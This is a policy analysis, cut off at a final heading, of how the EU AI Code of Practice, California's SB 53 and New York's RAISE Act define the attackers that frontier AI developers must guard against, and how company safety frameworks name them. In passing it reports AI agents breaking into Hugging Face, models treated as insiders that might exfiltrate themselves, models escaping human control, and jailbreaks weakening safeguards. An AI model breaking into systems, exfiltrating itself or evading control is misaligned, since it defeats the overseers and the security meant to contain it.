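Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that every signatory must assess. Its entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who want to cause harm, "or significantly increasing the potential impact" of their attacks. The entry on cyber offence has nearly the same wording. Lower barriers matter most for people who couldn't have attempted an attack before, while greater impact matters most for those who could already do some harm. A signatory should assess both, because the glossary's rule that items after "including" are a minimum also applies to "includes".

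The "or" in such a list usually doesn't let the company pick just one item. For example, a police unit ordered to investigate "crimes including theft or fraud" can't ignore fraud.

Scenarios about novices alone probably don't cover both halves of the sentence, lower barriers and greater impact. The text doesn't specify whose impact has to increase, so a novice's could count. But a novice would usually have achieved nothing without the model, so for him greater impact means almost the same thing as lower barriers. If scenarios about novices were enough, the drafters would have had little reason to add the half about impact.

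As a last resort, the company can appeal to the word "appropriate" in Measure 2.2, which gives it some freedom over how many scenarios to write. The glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Whether a set of scenarios without skilled attackers is suitable depends on the model. If tests show that specialists gain nothing from using the model, the company can reasonably concentrate on novices. That result is easier to show for a model limited to textbook knowledge than for one that can do original research.

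A company might also leave out experts because there are so few of them. Appendix 1.2.2 makes that difficult, because its list of characteristics that signatories should consider includes "asymmetric impact", where a small number of actors can cause disproportionate harm.

So Appendix 1.4 doesn't let a company consider only novice attackers unless it has a reason, based on the model, for leaving out everyone else. But a company could add a science graduate with $20,000 and argue that it had now covered people who could already do some harm. The appendix doesn't clearly require it to add a team of specialists with millions of dollars.

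The appendix gives even less guidance on the other specified risks. It defines "harmful manipulation" as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, and doesn't mention malicious actors. This definition could cover a foreign government, a political campaign or a fraudster. The entry on weapons also covers accidents, so the relevant people may include a well-meaning scientist who follows bad advice.

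Leaving the choice this open is reasonable in some ways. Ten cybersecurity professionals are a sensible benchmark for theft because every thief wants roughly the same thing, but misuse takes different skills for different harms, and someone who is dangerous with a pathogen may be harmless with a computer. A demanding minimum could also hurt legitimate users, because the surest way to deny help to malicious expert biologists is to refuse almost all advanced questions about biology. Recital (f) encourages methods that reduce biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". But these are arguments against using one minimum for every risk, and the Code could have set separate minimums for weapons and cyberattacks, each with one unskilled and one skilled attacker. Appendix 1.4 already comes close to making that distinction.

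### A novice and a funded team

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice. A company is deciding whether to release a model that might help someone complete a weapons project. Its own criteria allow a risk of at most one additional successful attack per 100 years.

| | Lone novice | Funded expert team |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | One untrained person, $2,000 | Six specialists, $3 million, one year |
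| Expected attempts | 20 a year | One every five years |
| Study of how much the model helps | 30 novices for 20 working days (600 person-days) | 15 specialists for 80 working days (1,200 person-days) |
| Attempts to defeat the safeguards | Two testers for 10 days (20 person-days) | Ten testers for 60 days (600 person-days) |
| Safeguards tested | Refusals and filters | Refusals, filters, customer vetting, limits on fine-tuning, and monitoring across accounts |
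| Success rate without the model | 0.01% | 10% |
| Success rate with the model once the safeguards fail | 0.5% | 25% |
| Share of attackers the safeguards stop | 95% | 30% |

The novice gets past the safeguards 5 per cent of the time, so his average chance of success is 0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × 0.01%, or about 0.035 per cent. Twenty such attempts a year produce about 0.7 successful attacks per 100 years, compared with 0.2 without the model. The model adds about 0.5, so the company can release it.

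The model and safeguards are the same as in the other assessment. The team gets past the safeguards 70 per cent of the time, so its average chance of success is 20.5 per cent (0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 10%). With one attempt every five years, it would succeed 4.1 times per 100 years, compared with 2 without the model. The model adds 2.1 successful attacks, more than twice what the company accepts. Under Measure 4.2, the company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk.

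A company that had written only the novice scenario might still notice that its model could solve problems specialists find hard, because the state-of-the-art rule would have made its engineers test the model's full capabilities. But the company would have no study of how much that ability helps a specialist, and no evidence of how long its safeguards hold against one. An official at the AI Office might notice this gap, because the company's Model Report must compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model is fully elicited.

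The novice result also depends on how well the safeguards work. If someone publishes a working jailbreak and the safeguards then stop only half of the novices, each attempt has about a 0.26 per cent chance of success. The model then adds about 4.9 successful attacks per 100 years, more than the expert team does, even though the novices are no more skilled than before. When a company matches the "elicitation capabilities" of a novice, it should therefore include whatever the novice could copy from other people. Appendix 3.3 supports this, because it requires signatories to consider the probability that their safeguards will become more or less effective.

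### Expert-level assistance

The state laws address misuse through their definition of catastrophic risk, which is the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*. One of the three routes to catastrophe in the definition is a model "providing expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Expert-level" describes the help, so the recipient could be a teenager, a chemist working outside her own field or a government laboratory.

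The definition also requires that the developer's conduct "materially contribute" to the harm. Attacks by novices meet this requirement most easily, because expert-level help contributes most when the attacker isn't an expert. The definition also covers a specialist who lacked one crucial skill, since she may have gained a great deal from the model. If she could have managed without it, she may have gained nothing material.

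SB 53 doesn't use the word "novices", although California's legislators knew of the concern about them. A press release on the California State Senate website quotes the governor's expert group as finding growing evidence of weapons risks "for novices". The act doesn't use the word "misuse" either, although the July 2025 version would have required developers to describe how they tested for it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final act mentions "malicious uses" only in its findings, and the corresponding finding in New York's S. 8828 omits the phrase.

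A company that plans only for novice attackers is at less legal risk under SB 53 and the RAISE Act than under the Code. Both acts require its framework to describe how it defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations based on the results of its assessments. If its threshold is "can guide someone without scientific training through the whole project", a model that helps only specialists never reaches it. Neither act has an equivalent of the Code's Appendix 3.2, which requires the tests to match the attacker. A prosecutor could argue that the company had described how it handles only part of the catastrophic risk. The company could answer that it had described its approach, and in California that answer would probably succeed.

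### Hackers who stay at the keyboard

A cyberattack meets the definition only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which excludes many people who misuse a model. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* shortens this to an "autonomous" cyberattack.

If a criminal gang tells a model to attack a hospital network and leaves it to run for a week, the attack fits the definition, provided that it does enough harm. The attack doesn't fit if a gang member reads the model's suggestions and chooses each next step. The developer therefore has to write less about criminals who direct the model more closely.

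The word "meaningful" prevents the worst version of this result, in which a single glance at a screen would take an attack outside the definition. A law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026) omits the word and refers to conduct with "no human oversight". Under the actual text, a court could decide that a criminal who checked on the model once a day wasn't meaningfully overseeing it.

The July version of SB 53 had no such gap, because it covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By September, legislators had narrowed several definitions to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The definition covers a model that helps people make weapons, even though human weapon-makers are an old problem, so the fact that human hackers are also an old problem is a weak reason for the change. The Code is broader on cyberattacks,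 because it defines cyber risk as "enabling" large-scale, sophisticated attacks, whoever directs them.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The casualty and damage thresholds exclude some attackers based on how much harm their attacks cause, without specifying who the attackers are. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the casualty threshold. Casualties and property damage don't appear to be combined. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both thresholds.

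The harm must also come from "a single incident". Suppose a fraudster sets a model to work alone, and it cheats 600,000 people out of $2,000 each over a year. The total is $1.2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 600,000 separate incidents. The July version would have made that argument harder because it also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct". But the July version required more than 100 casualties, so the final version is stricter about attacks on people.

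Falls in share prices don't count as property damage under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If an attack on a listed company destroys $300 million of data and equipment and its shares then lose $5 billion in value, only the $300 million counts.

These thresholds apply equally to a lone novice and a foreign army if each could foreseeably kill more than 50 people. In practice, they encourage developers to prioritise attackers who can cause mass harm. For weapons, that includes a novice only if the model makes up for most of what he lacks.

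New York's amended act adds that a large developer may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm, most obviously the misuser in a misuse case. This probably matters little for penalties under the act, which are for failures such as breaking one's own framework, regardless of who caused a death. An early print of the RAISE Act, S. 6953-A, would have attributed a misuser's harm to the developer only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the misuser to inflict it, a test close to the lower barriers in Appendix 1.4.

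### Information that is already public

California and New York both exclude risks from information a model gives out if the public could already find it elsewhere in a "substantially similar form", not counting the output of foundation models. If a model repeats a paragraph from an encyclopaedia, its developer needn't treat that as a catastrophic risk. Without this exclusion, developers might feel obliged to block ordinary chemistry lessons.

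How far the exclusion extends depends on the meaning of "substantially similar form". Suppose a model combines relevant public facts scattered across 40 specialist papers into one clear explanation for a beginner. The better reading is that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the beginner couldn't have found a similar explanation elsewhere. The developer could argue that the information is the same and only the presentation has changed, but that would make the word "form" redundant.

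The attacker's skill affects this question, although the exclusion doesn't mention it. An expert could have assembled the 40 papers himself, so the model would have saved him some time, but it gave the novice help he couldn't have got elsewhere. A company that tests only whether the facts are available online would miss that difference.

The exclusion covers only information, not other kinds of help. If a model reviews a user's failed attempts and works out what went wrong, its advice is specific to that user's project and would not be found in any library. A developer also cannot rely on a competitor's model having already given the same answer, because the public source must be something other than a foundation model.

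The Code has no such exclusion, but it makes a similar comparison, because a model that adds nothing to what people can already find doesn't "significantly" lower barriers to entry.

### Lawful activity of the federal government

The definition of catastrophic risk names only one possible attacker, the federal government, and excludes risks from its "lawful activity". If an American military unit lawfully uses a model to disable an enemy's power grid, the developer's framework doesn't have to address the damage, even if it exceeds $1 billion. This exclusion wasn't in the July definition, and the committee's September analysis lists it among the changes made to address opposition.

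The exclusion is narrower than it may seem:

- It doesn't cover unlawful federal activity, such as an official using an agency's account to commit a crime. A developer may find it hard to tell in advance which operations are lawful, especially if they are secret.
- It doesn't cover state or local government, so a Californian police department gets no exemption.
- It doesn't cover foreign governments, including allies of the United States.
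- It doesn't cover someone who steals a federal agency's access to a model and uses it for an attack.

SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity is less clear for contractors. A company carrying out a lawful federal order is probably taking part in federal activity, but the same company working for another client is not. It is also unclear whether the exclusion applies when a model escapes human control during a lawful federal operation, because the risk could be attributed to the operation or to the escape. SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours reading the exclusion narrowly and keeping the escape within the definition of catastrophic risk.

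The exclusion removes a risk from the definition but doesn't exempt any model or customer. A developer that sells a model to the Pentagon must still describe how it handles the risk that criminals will misuse the same model. SB 53 also doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. For example, if a contract prohibited the developer from publishing anything about a particular model, the developer wouldn't have to publish what SB 53 otherwise requires about that model. Section 1426 of New York's RAISE Act, which lists the act's exceptions, includes none for conflicts with federal contracts.

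The legislators excluded only one government's lawful activity from the definition, which implies that the definition includes the activity of other governments. If a foreign intelligence service could foreseeably use a model to help build a weapon, and the other conditions are met, the risk is catastrophic under both acts. The developer's framework must then describe how the developer handles that kind of risk, but it can do so in general terms, without mentioning foreign states.

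## The attackers companies have named since the rules took effect

Signatories send their full Security Goals only to the AI Office, so outsiders have to rely on the safety frameworks that companies publish. A company whose published framework doesn't mention foreign states may still have named them in its Security Goal.

OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the Code. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is version 2 of the document Meta used to call its Frontier AI Framework. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026.

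Anthropic has two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic announced as its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", explains among other things how the company protects its weights. Its voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. The list of attackers in the table below comes from version 2.2 of the voluntary policy, which Anthropic adopted two months before the Code appeared and has since replaced, so it shows the company's position just before the rules.

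| Company and document | Named for theft | Excluded, or given less protection | Named for misuse | The Code's two defined classes | Signed the Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, 14 May 2025 (since replaced) | Hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, employees, states using untargeted methods | States that target Anthropic specifically; about ten non-state groups with state-level resources; sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Anyone making "persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability | Both in part, without numbers | Yes |
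| OpenAI, undated | "Insider threats", but no class of outsider | None stated | Novices, experts, "small organizations" | Insiders only, without numbers | Yes |
| Google, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors" | States, for models that are dangerous only through misuse | "Low to medium resourced actors" for weapons | Both, without numbers | Yes |
| Meta, version 2 | "Internal and external threat actors" | None stated | State and non-state, high-skill and low-skill | Neither as the Code defines it | No |
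| xAI, 30 June 2026 | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored and "other foreseeable actors" | None stated | Independent malicious actors and states | Both, without numbers | Yes |

Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have also signed the Code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

None of the five companies repeats the Code's figures of ten professionals and EUR 1 million. (The "about ten" in Anthropic's row is the number of groups it excluded, not the number of people in a group.) Google comes closest, because it mentions RAND's OC3 category, from which the drafters took the figures, but only to argue that certain people are too weak to belong to that category.

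### Which thieves they plan for

xAI has the widest list. It promises to maintain a "Security Goal", the Code's own term, and to review it every year. "Other foreseeable actors" is a slightly broader promise than the Code's "other expected threat actors". By including state-sponsored attackers, xAI also avoids the argument over whether states are "expected". However, the framework doesn't contain the goal itself, and nothing in it shows how large a gang or how determined a state xAI has in mind.

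Anthropic's 2025 list was more informative because it also specified which attackers were out of scope. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes both parts. The list sorted state hackers by method. Anthropic planned to stop an intelligence service that sent the same phishing email to a thousand companies, but not one that designed an attack for Anthropic's own systems or recruited one of its engineers.

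Anthropic's stated reason was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. That is plausible for a model whose main danger is explaining known weapons science to beginners, since a state already employs people who understand it. It is less plausible for a model that finds software flaws, because even a well-equipped intelligence service could benefit from finding more flaws. Anthropic's reasoning also depends on the thief not sharing the model.

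The controls promised in the policy covered "basic insider risk", but sophisticated and state-compromised insiders were out of scope. A signatory to the Code could hardly include the same exclusion in its Security Goal now, because the Code's insider threats include industrial spies, and a spy able to get through the hiring process is probably sophisticated.

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each dangerous capability and explains why it doesn't recommend a higher one. For models that could do severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state to RAND's Security Level 2. RAND's own benchmark for such outsiders is Level 3, so Google's extra measures have to extend protection from an attacker with $10,000 to a gang with $1 million. Google lists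 these measures only as examples of what the level "may include".

Google does not recommend Security Level 3 for weapons because, it argues, the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the strength of an OC3 group. This argument holds only if thieves steal the weights for their own use. A gang with no interest in pathogens can still sell the weights to someone who is interested, or post them online for anyone to download.

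On cyberattacks, Google writes that a model with this capability "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but that stronger security is probably not worth the cost to innovation, because defenders could use automated tools and society could adapt after a theft. The remark about state actors makes it harder for Google to tell the AI Office that it doesn't expect states to attack such a model, although saying that they "might" be interested is not the same as expecting an attack. The cost argument may also carry less weight with the Office than in Google's framework, since the Code's recital on proportionality mentions risk and not expense.

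Google plans for stronger thieves when a model can help build better models. It recommends Security Level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development. For a model that can replace any of Google's research teams at about the same cost, it recommends Security Level 4, RAND's benchmark for state-scale operations. Google adds that the whole industry must adopt Level 4 at that point, so it isn't clear what Google would do if its competitors refused.

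Two features of Google's framework suggest that its Security Goal must contain more than the public text. First, the recommended levels start only when a model reaches a critical capability, while the Code requires protection for every covered model unless a better one is available for download. Second, the framework lets Google accept a lower level if it matches the security that others apply to similar models. If a competitor kept an equally capable model behind weak defences, Google could decide that equally weak defences were adequate, because a thief could steal the competitor's model instead. The Code has no such exception. However, Google also writes that its security commonly exceeds the levels it recommends.

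OpenAI's security programme guards weights, training data and customer data against "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise". OpenAI then lists mitigations "to meet the goals described above". This wording closely follows the Code's phrase about meeting the Security Goal, but the goals OpenAI describes don't mention any attackers. The only attackers OpenAI names are insiders, in the heading of one row of its table.

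That doesn't mean OpenAI's defences are weak. It requires several people to approve certain access to weights, a safeguard the Code doesn't list. It also runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic by default. It lists this measure in the row on insiders, so it seems to treat its own models as possible insiders, as the Code does. Google likewise says its security measures protect against a model "exfiltrating itself".

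Meta promises a baseline of controls against theft or tampering by "internal and external threat actors", which is no more specific than SB 53's "internal or external parties". Oddly, Meta makes an exception for cost only for the most dangerous models. For models at its second-highest risk level, "high", it promises security protections to prevent tampering and theft. For models at the highest level, "critical", it promises to prevent them only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

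### Which misusers they plan for

Companies describe misusers more specifically than thieves, even though the rules require less of companies on misuse. Suppose the six specialists with $3 million from the earlier example want to produce a known biological agent that they could already make with some difficulty.

In one of Meta's scenarios, a "well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" obtains a high-impact agent and produces more of it. In another, the same kind of group improves a weaker agent. Meta has separate scenarios for small cells with low or moderate skill, and for a group with extensive resources that develops something new.

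OpenAI divides weapons risk into three tiers, and the specialists don't fit neatly into any of them:

- Tier 1 covers models that give experts only "minor uplift", meaning a little extra help.
- Tier 2 covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so its novice knows more than the untrained person in the earlier example.
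- Tier 3 covers models that enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process without human intervention.

A model that helps specialists a great deal with a known agent does more than Tier 1 describes, but it doesn't reach Tier 3 because the agent isn't new. It may reach Tier 2 if it would also help novices, but a model can help specialists in ways that novices couldn't exploit. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so it could still take the help to specialists into account, though the tiers don't call for that.

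Google DeepMind defines its critical level for weapons by how much a model helps "low to medium resourced actors". It doesn't define "medium", so it's unclear whether an attacker with $3 million would count. It also considers insiders who misuse a model, and concludes that ordinary background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with them for now.

xAI refers to a "malicious actor" when it discusses weapons, with no level of skill. On cyberattacks it is more precise. It expects models to lower barriers for less sophisticated attackers and to speed up operations by well-resourced ones, including advanced persistent threats. These are the same two effects, lower barriers and greater impact, that the Code requires signatories to assess.

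Describing a skilled misuser matters little if the safeguards don't have to stop someone that capable. Meta again gives the most detail. It assumes "competent, incentivized adversaries" whose methods depend on how the model is released. If the model is available only through Meta's own service, these adversaries may use the best available jailbreaks. If they can download or fine-tune the model, they may also train it further.

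Meta's example of a pass mark is less impressive. It requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on questions that could support biological weapons development, and at least 40 per cent of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to as many as 60 per cent of the questions under attack, which is little resistance to a competent adversary. Meta may raise the mark for more capable models, and it also tests whether a dangerous answer would help much in a real attempt.

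### What changed after July 2025

If the rules influenced what companies write about attackers, the documents should have changed after the Code appeared, and in ways that resemble it.

Google's framework has named more specific attackers since the Code was published. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced recommended security levels in version 2.0, on 4 February 2025, and described the aim as stopping "unauthorized actors" from taking weights. Version 3.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), followed on 22 September, after the Code. According to the list of changes in the current framework, Google raised the level for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation only in version 3.1, "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats". These are the two classes of attacker the Code defines. Google's examples of the new measures also include three of the Code's four listed protections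 against insiders: background checks, sandboxes and checks of training data, which Google describes using the Code's phrase "signs of tampering".

xAI's documents changed even more. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, described misusers as "bad actors". On 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, the company issued xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which declares that it complies with the Californian act. In that document, xAI claimed that its security was sufficient to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor". Six months later it had added insiders and states, adopted the term "Security Goal" and cited the Code in footnotes.

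xAI also dropped something. In December it claimed that its security was good enough to stop a particular kind of thief. In June it promised to keep a document identifying the attackers that its defences "are designed to protect against". The list is longer, but the claim about any one attacker is weaker, because a company can design a defence against an attacker without being confident that it works. The June framework also omits a figure from December, when xAI would release a system only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

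OpenAI changed less on this point. It published version 2 of its voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the blog AI Lab Watch, expressed a wish for OpenAI to discuss which attackers it did and didn't mean to withstand. OpenAI's later governance framework organises security under headings that match the Code's, such as "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", but still doesn't specify which outsiders OpenAI plans to stop.

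Anthropic named the attackers it would defend against before the rules existed, so the Code can't explain why it first published a list. Version 2.1 of its policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, in its last change before the Code, Anthropic made the list less demanding by amending a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The Code would have been a reason to narrow that exclusion. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports, with notes on its old security levels in an appendix.

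### Other possible causes

The new wording could have come from RAND rather than from the Code. Google cites RAND's 2024 report, and the Code's drafters also relied on it, so Google's text and the Code would share some ideas even if Google had never read the Code. But RAND's influence doesn't explain everything, because RAND doesn't use "Security Goal" as a legal term and xAI cites the Code by name.

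A better rival explanation is that models have become more capable. In December 2025, xAI wrote that independent tests had found its models less capable at offensive hacking than a human professional, so it relied on basic refusals. By June 2026, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with planning and carrying out cyber campaigns. A company that believes this has reason to worry about state attackers whether or not it has signed any commitment. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for changing its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that models were essentially chat programs when Anthropic wrote the original in 2023, whereas they can now run code, use computers and act on their own.

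Anthropic's behaviour before the Code, when no law required it to name attackers, also supports this explanation. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards, so it introduced security measures against "non-state threat actors" as a precaution, according to its report on the release.

Competition probably pushes companies to promise less. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic's main reason for its February 2026 rewrite was that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not. Google similarly writes that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole industry applies them. These arguments can explain why companies leave out state attackers, but they don't explain why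 xAI added them.

Competition for customers could have the opposite effect. xAI's June framework adopts NIST 800-171, an American security standard for contractors that hold sensitive government information. The December version didn't mention the standard. A company that wants government contracts may want to show that it takes the threat from foreign states seriously.

The incidents of summer 2026 came too late to explain most of these changes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, after Google and xAI had published their current frameworks. The incidents may influence the next versions more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave the break-in and the hacking ability of the company's forthcoming Astra model as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment. The same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting its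 Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the new version names the company's own models as attackers, the incidents will be a more likely cause than the Code, which had listed models as insiders a year earlier.

The timing suggests that enforcement mattered more than signing. Google and xAI named both insiders and outside non-state attackers in April and June 2026, many months after the Code appeared but shortly before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules on 2 August. Meta, which didn't sign the Code, offers a rough comparison. Its wording is closer to SB 53's than to the Code's, but one company is too few to prove much. There is fairly good evidence that the Code changed how Google and xAI describe their attackers. It is much harder to tell whether the Code also changed their defences, because a company can start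 to name an attacker it was already defending against.

### The same attackers for Europe and America

These documents don't give European and American readers different lists of attackers. OpenAI uses one text for both places, although different subsidiaries are responsible for complying in each. Anthropic has one compliance framework for SB 53 and its other legal duties. xAI's two frameworks name different attackers. The earlier one refers to California and the later one to the Code, but the later one replaced the earlier one for everyone.

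Combining two sets of rules in one document can obscure the differences between them. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes harm involving "greater than 50 fatalities", but SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the Californian threshold but not OpenAI's description of it. The definition may still cover such an attack, because OpenAI introduces the figure with "including".

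The more important division is between what companies write for regulators and what they write voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a compliance document and a voluntary policy, and both say the voluntary policy may go beyond what the law requires. A company can therefore put its most specific statements about attackers in its voluntary policy. Anthropic's voluntary policy, for example, identified the thieves the company had in mind in 2025.

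### What independent reviewers found

Few outside comparisons focus on attackers. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (November 2025), which compares eight companies' practices with the Code's measures, including the one on the Security Goal. It credits Anthropic with "clearly defined threat actors within scope and out of scope", but that judgement is based on a security standard that Anthropic has since rewritten.

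METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These include Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, but none from Mistral. METR lists securing model weights as a common element, which it describes as preventing access by "unauthorized actors". That phrase fits both a policy that lists seven kinds of thief and one that lists none, so the comparison shows that companies agree on protecting weights, but not which attackers they would protect them from.

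A company can sign the Code, or name every class of attacker in it, and still do badly on safety as a whole. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded companies in six domains. Anthropic came first overall, and Mistral came last even though it had signed the Code. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, with a failing grade, at about the time it published the widest list of thieves in the table. The index covers much more than security, so these results don't show that xAI's list is insincere.

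Reviewers have also disagreed with companies about particular promises. A review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new security level as one of the main improvements but criticises Google for still relying on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

Anthropic had promised to defend against "corporate espionage teams". The LessWrong post about the company argued that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Anthropic was probably not secure against them. Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models in their own data centres, so a hostile team there would start much closer to the weights than an ordinary criminal gang. Anthropic's policy excluded sophisticated insiders, but the post argued that employees of the cloud companies aren't insiders in the policy's sense. It also considered whether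 the policy's exclusion for groups with state-level resources could cover companies of that size.

Outsiders could have this argument only because Anthropic had named the attackers it would defend against. OpenAI's framework doesn't promise to stop any particular outside attacker, so nobody could make the same case against it.

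## How far a company is held to the attackers it names

Regulators can make Anthropic act, whereas critics could only argue with the company about its list of attackers. What regulators can do depends on which document contains the promise to defend against those attackers and whether anyone can check that the company keeps it.

Suppose a company covered by all three sets of rules concludes that a foreign state may want to steal its newest model. It names state hackers in its Security Goal and in the framework it publishes for California and New York. In its Model Report and its framework, it also promises to check the software of every supplier that can reach its servers. Eight months later, it cancels the supplier checks to save money without updating the Model Report or the framework, but no theft has occurred so far.

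### The Security Goal in the Model Report

The AI Office learns about the state hackers from the company's Model Report. Under Measure 7.7 in the European Commission's text of the Code, the company must supply the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can launch with an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify the model's risks but need not contain the Security Goal, so the AI Office might not learn which attackers the company named until three weeks after launch.

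The public may never learn which attackers a company names in its Security Goal. Measure 10.2 requires the company to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the company can remove whatever would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the security mitigations, but the measure doesn't mention the Security Goal. A company could therefore name a foreign intelligence service to the AI Office and publish only that it encrypts its weights.

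The AI Office is less certain to hear about the cancelled checks. Signatories must update the Model Reports of their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, tends to do and has access to) are unchanged. A company that weakens its defences without changing any of these can therefore skip the routine update. It must still update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, but the company is the first to judge whether it has such grounds.

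Any update must include a changelog explaining how and why the report changed. If the company deleted state hackers from its Security Goal, it would have to give the AI Office a reason. This partly makes up for the Code not requiring a reason for the original choice of attackers.

### Information requests, evaluations and fines

Article 91 of the AI Act also lets the Commission request a provider's compliance documents and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is made. The Commission calls its technical discussions with providers a "first tool of choice", so the company would probably have an informal conversation about its suppliers before it received a formal request.

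The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the fines. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the AI Act;
- fails to comply with an information request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested;
- refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

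The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, that is EUR 600 million. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Breaking the Code is not itself grounds for a fine. To fine the company for cancelling the supplier checks, the Commission would have to show that the company infringed the Act, most obviously the Article 55 duty to ensure adequate cybersecurity. The company could admit that it broke its promise but argue that its remaining defences were adequate. However, it had told the AI Office that it needed to stop state hackers and that supplier checks would help it do so, so the Commission could judge the adequacy of those defences against the attacker the company named.

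The outdated Model Report may not be an easier case, even though it now contains a false statement. Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as Article 91 requests, so that clause may cover only answers to those requests. The AI Office can avoid this problem by formally asking whether the supplier checks still take place.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to the law-firm analysis on Mondaq. Evaluation works well for checking promises about misuse, since officials can try to jailbreak the model themselves, but poorly for promises about theft, because a model's outputs don't show whether a supplier's software has a security flaw. The analysis also describes powers to interview people and inspect premises, but these apply only to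 the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, not to general-purpose models.

For theft, the AI Office therefore relies mostly on what companies and their employees tell it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool that people working with model providers, such as an engineer who knew about the cancelled checks, can use to report possible violations.

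The AI Office also needs enough experts to ask good questions. When the Code appeared, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also complained that it was "nobody's job" there to follow frontier AI developments. Officials who don't follow those developments will struggle to tell a company which attackers it should have expected.

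### Signatories and companies outside the Code

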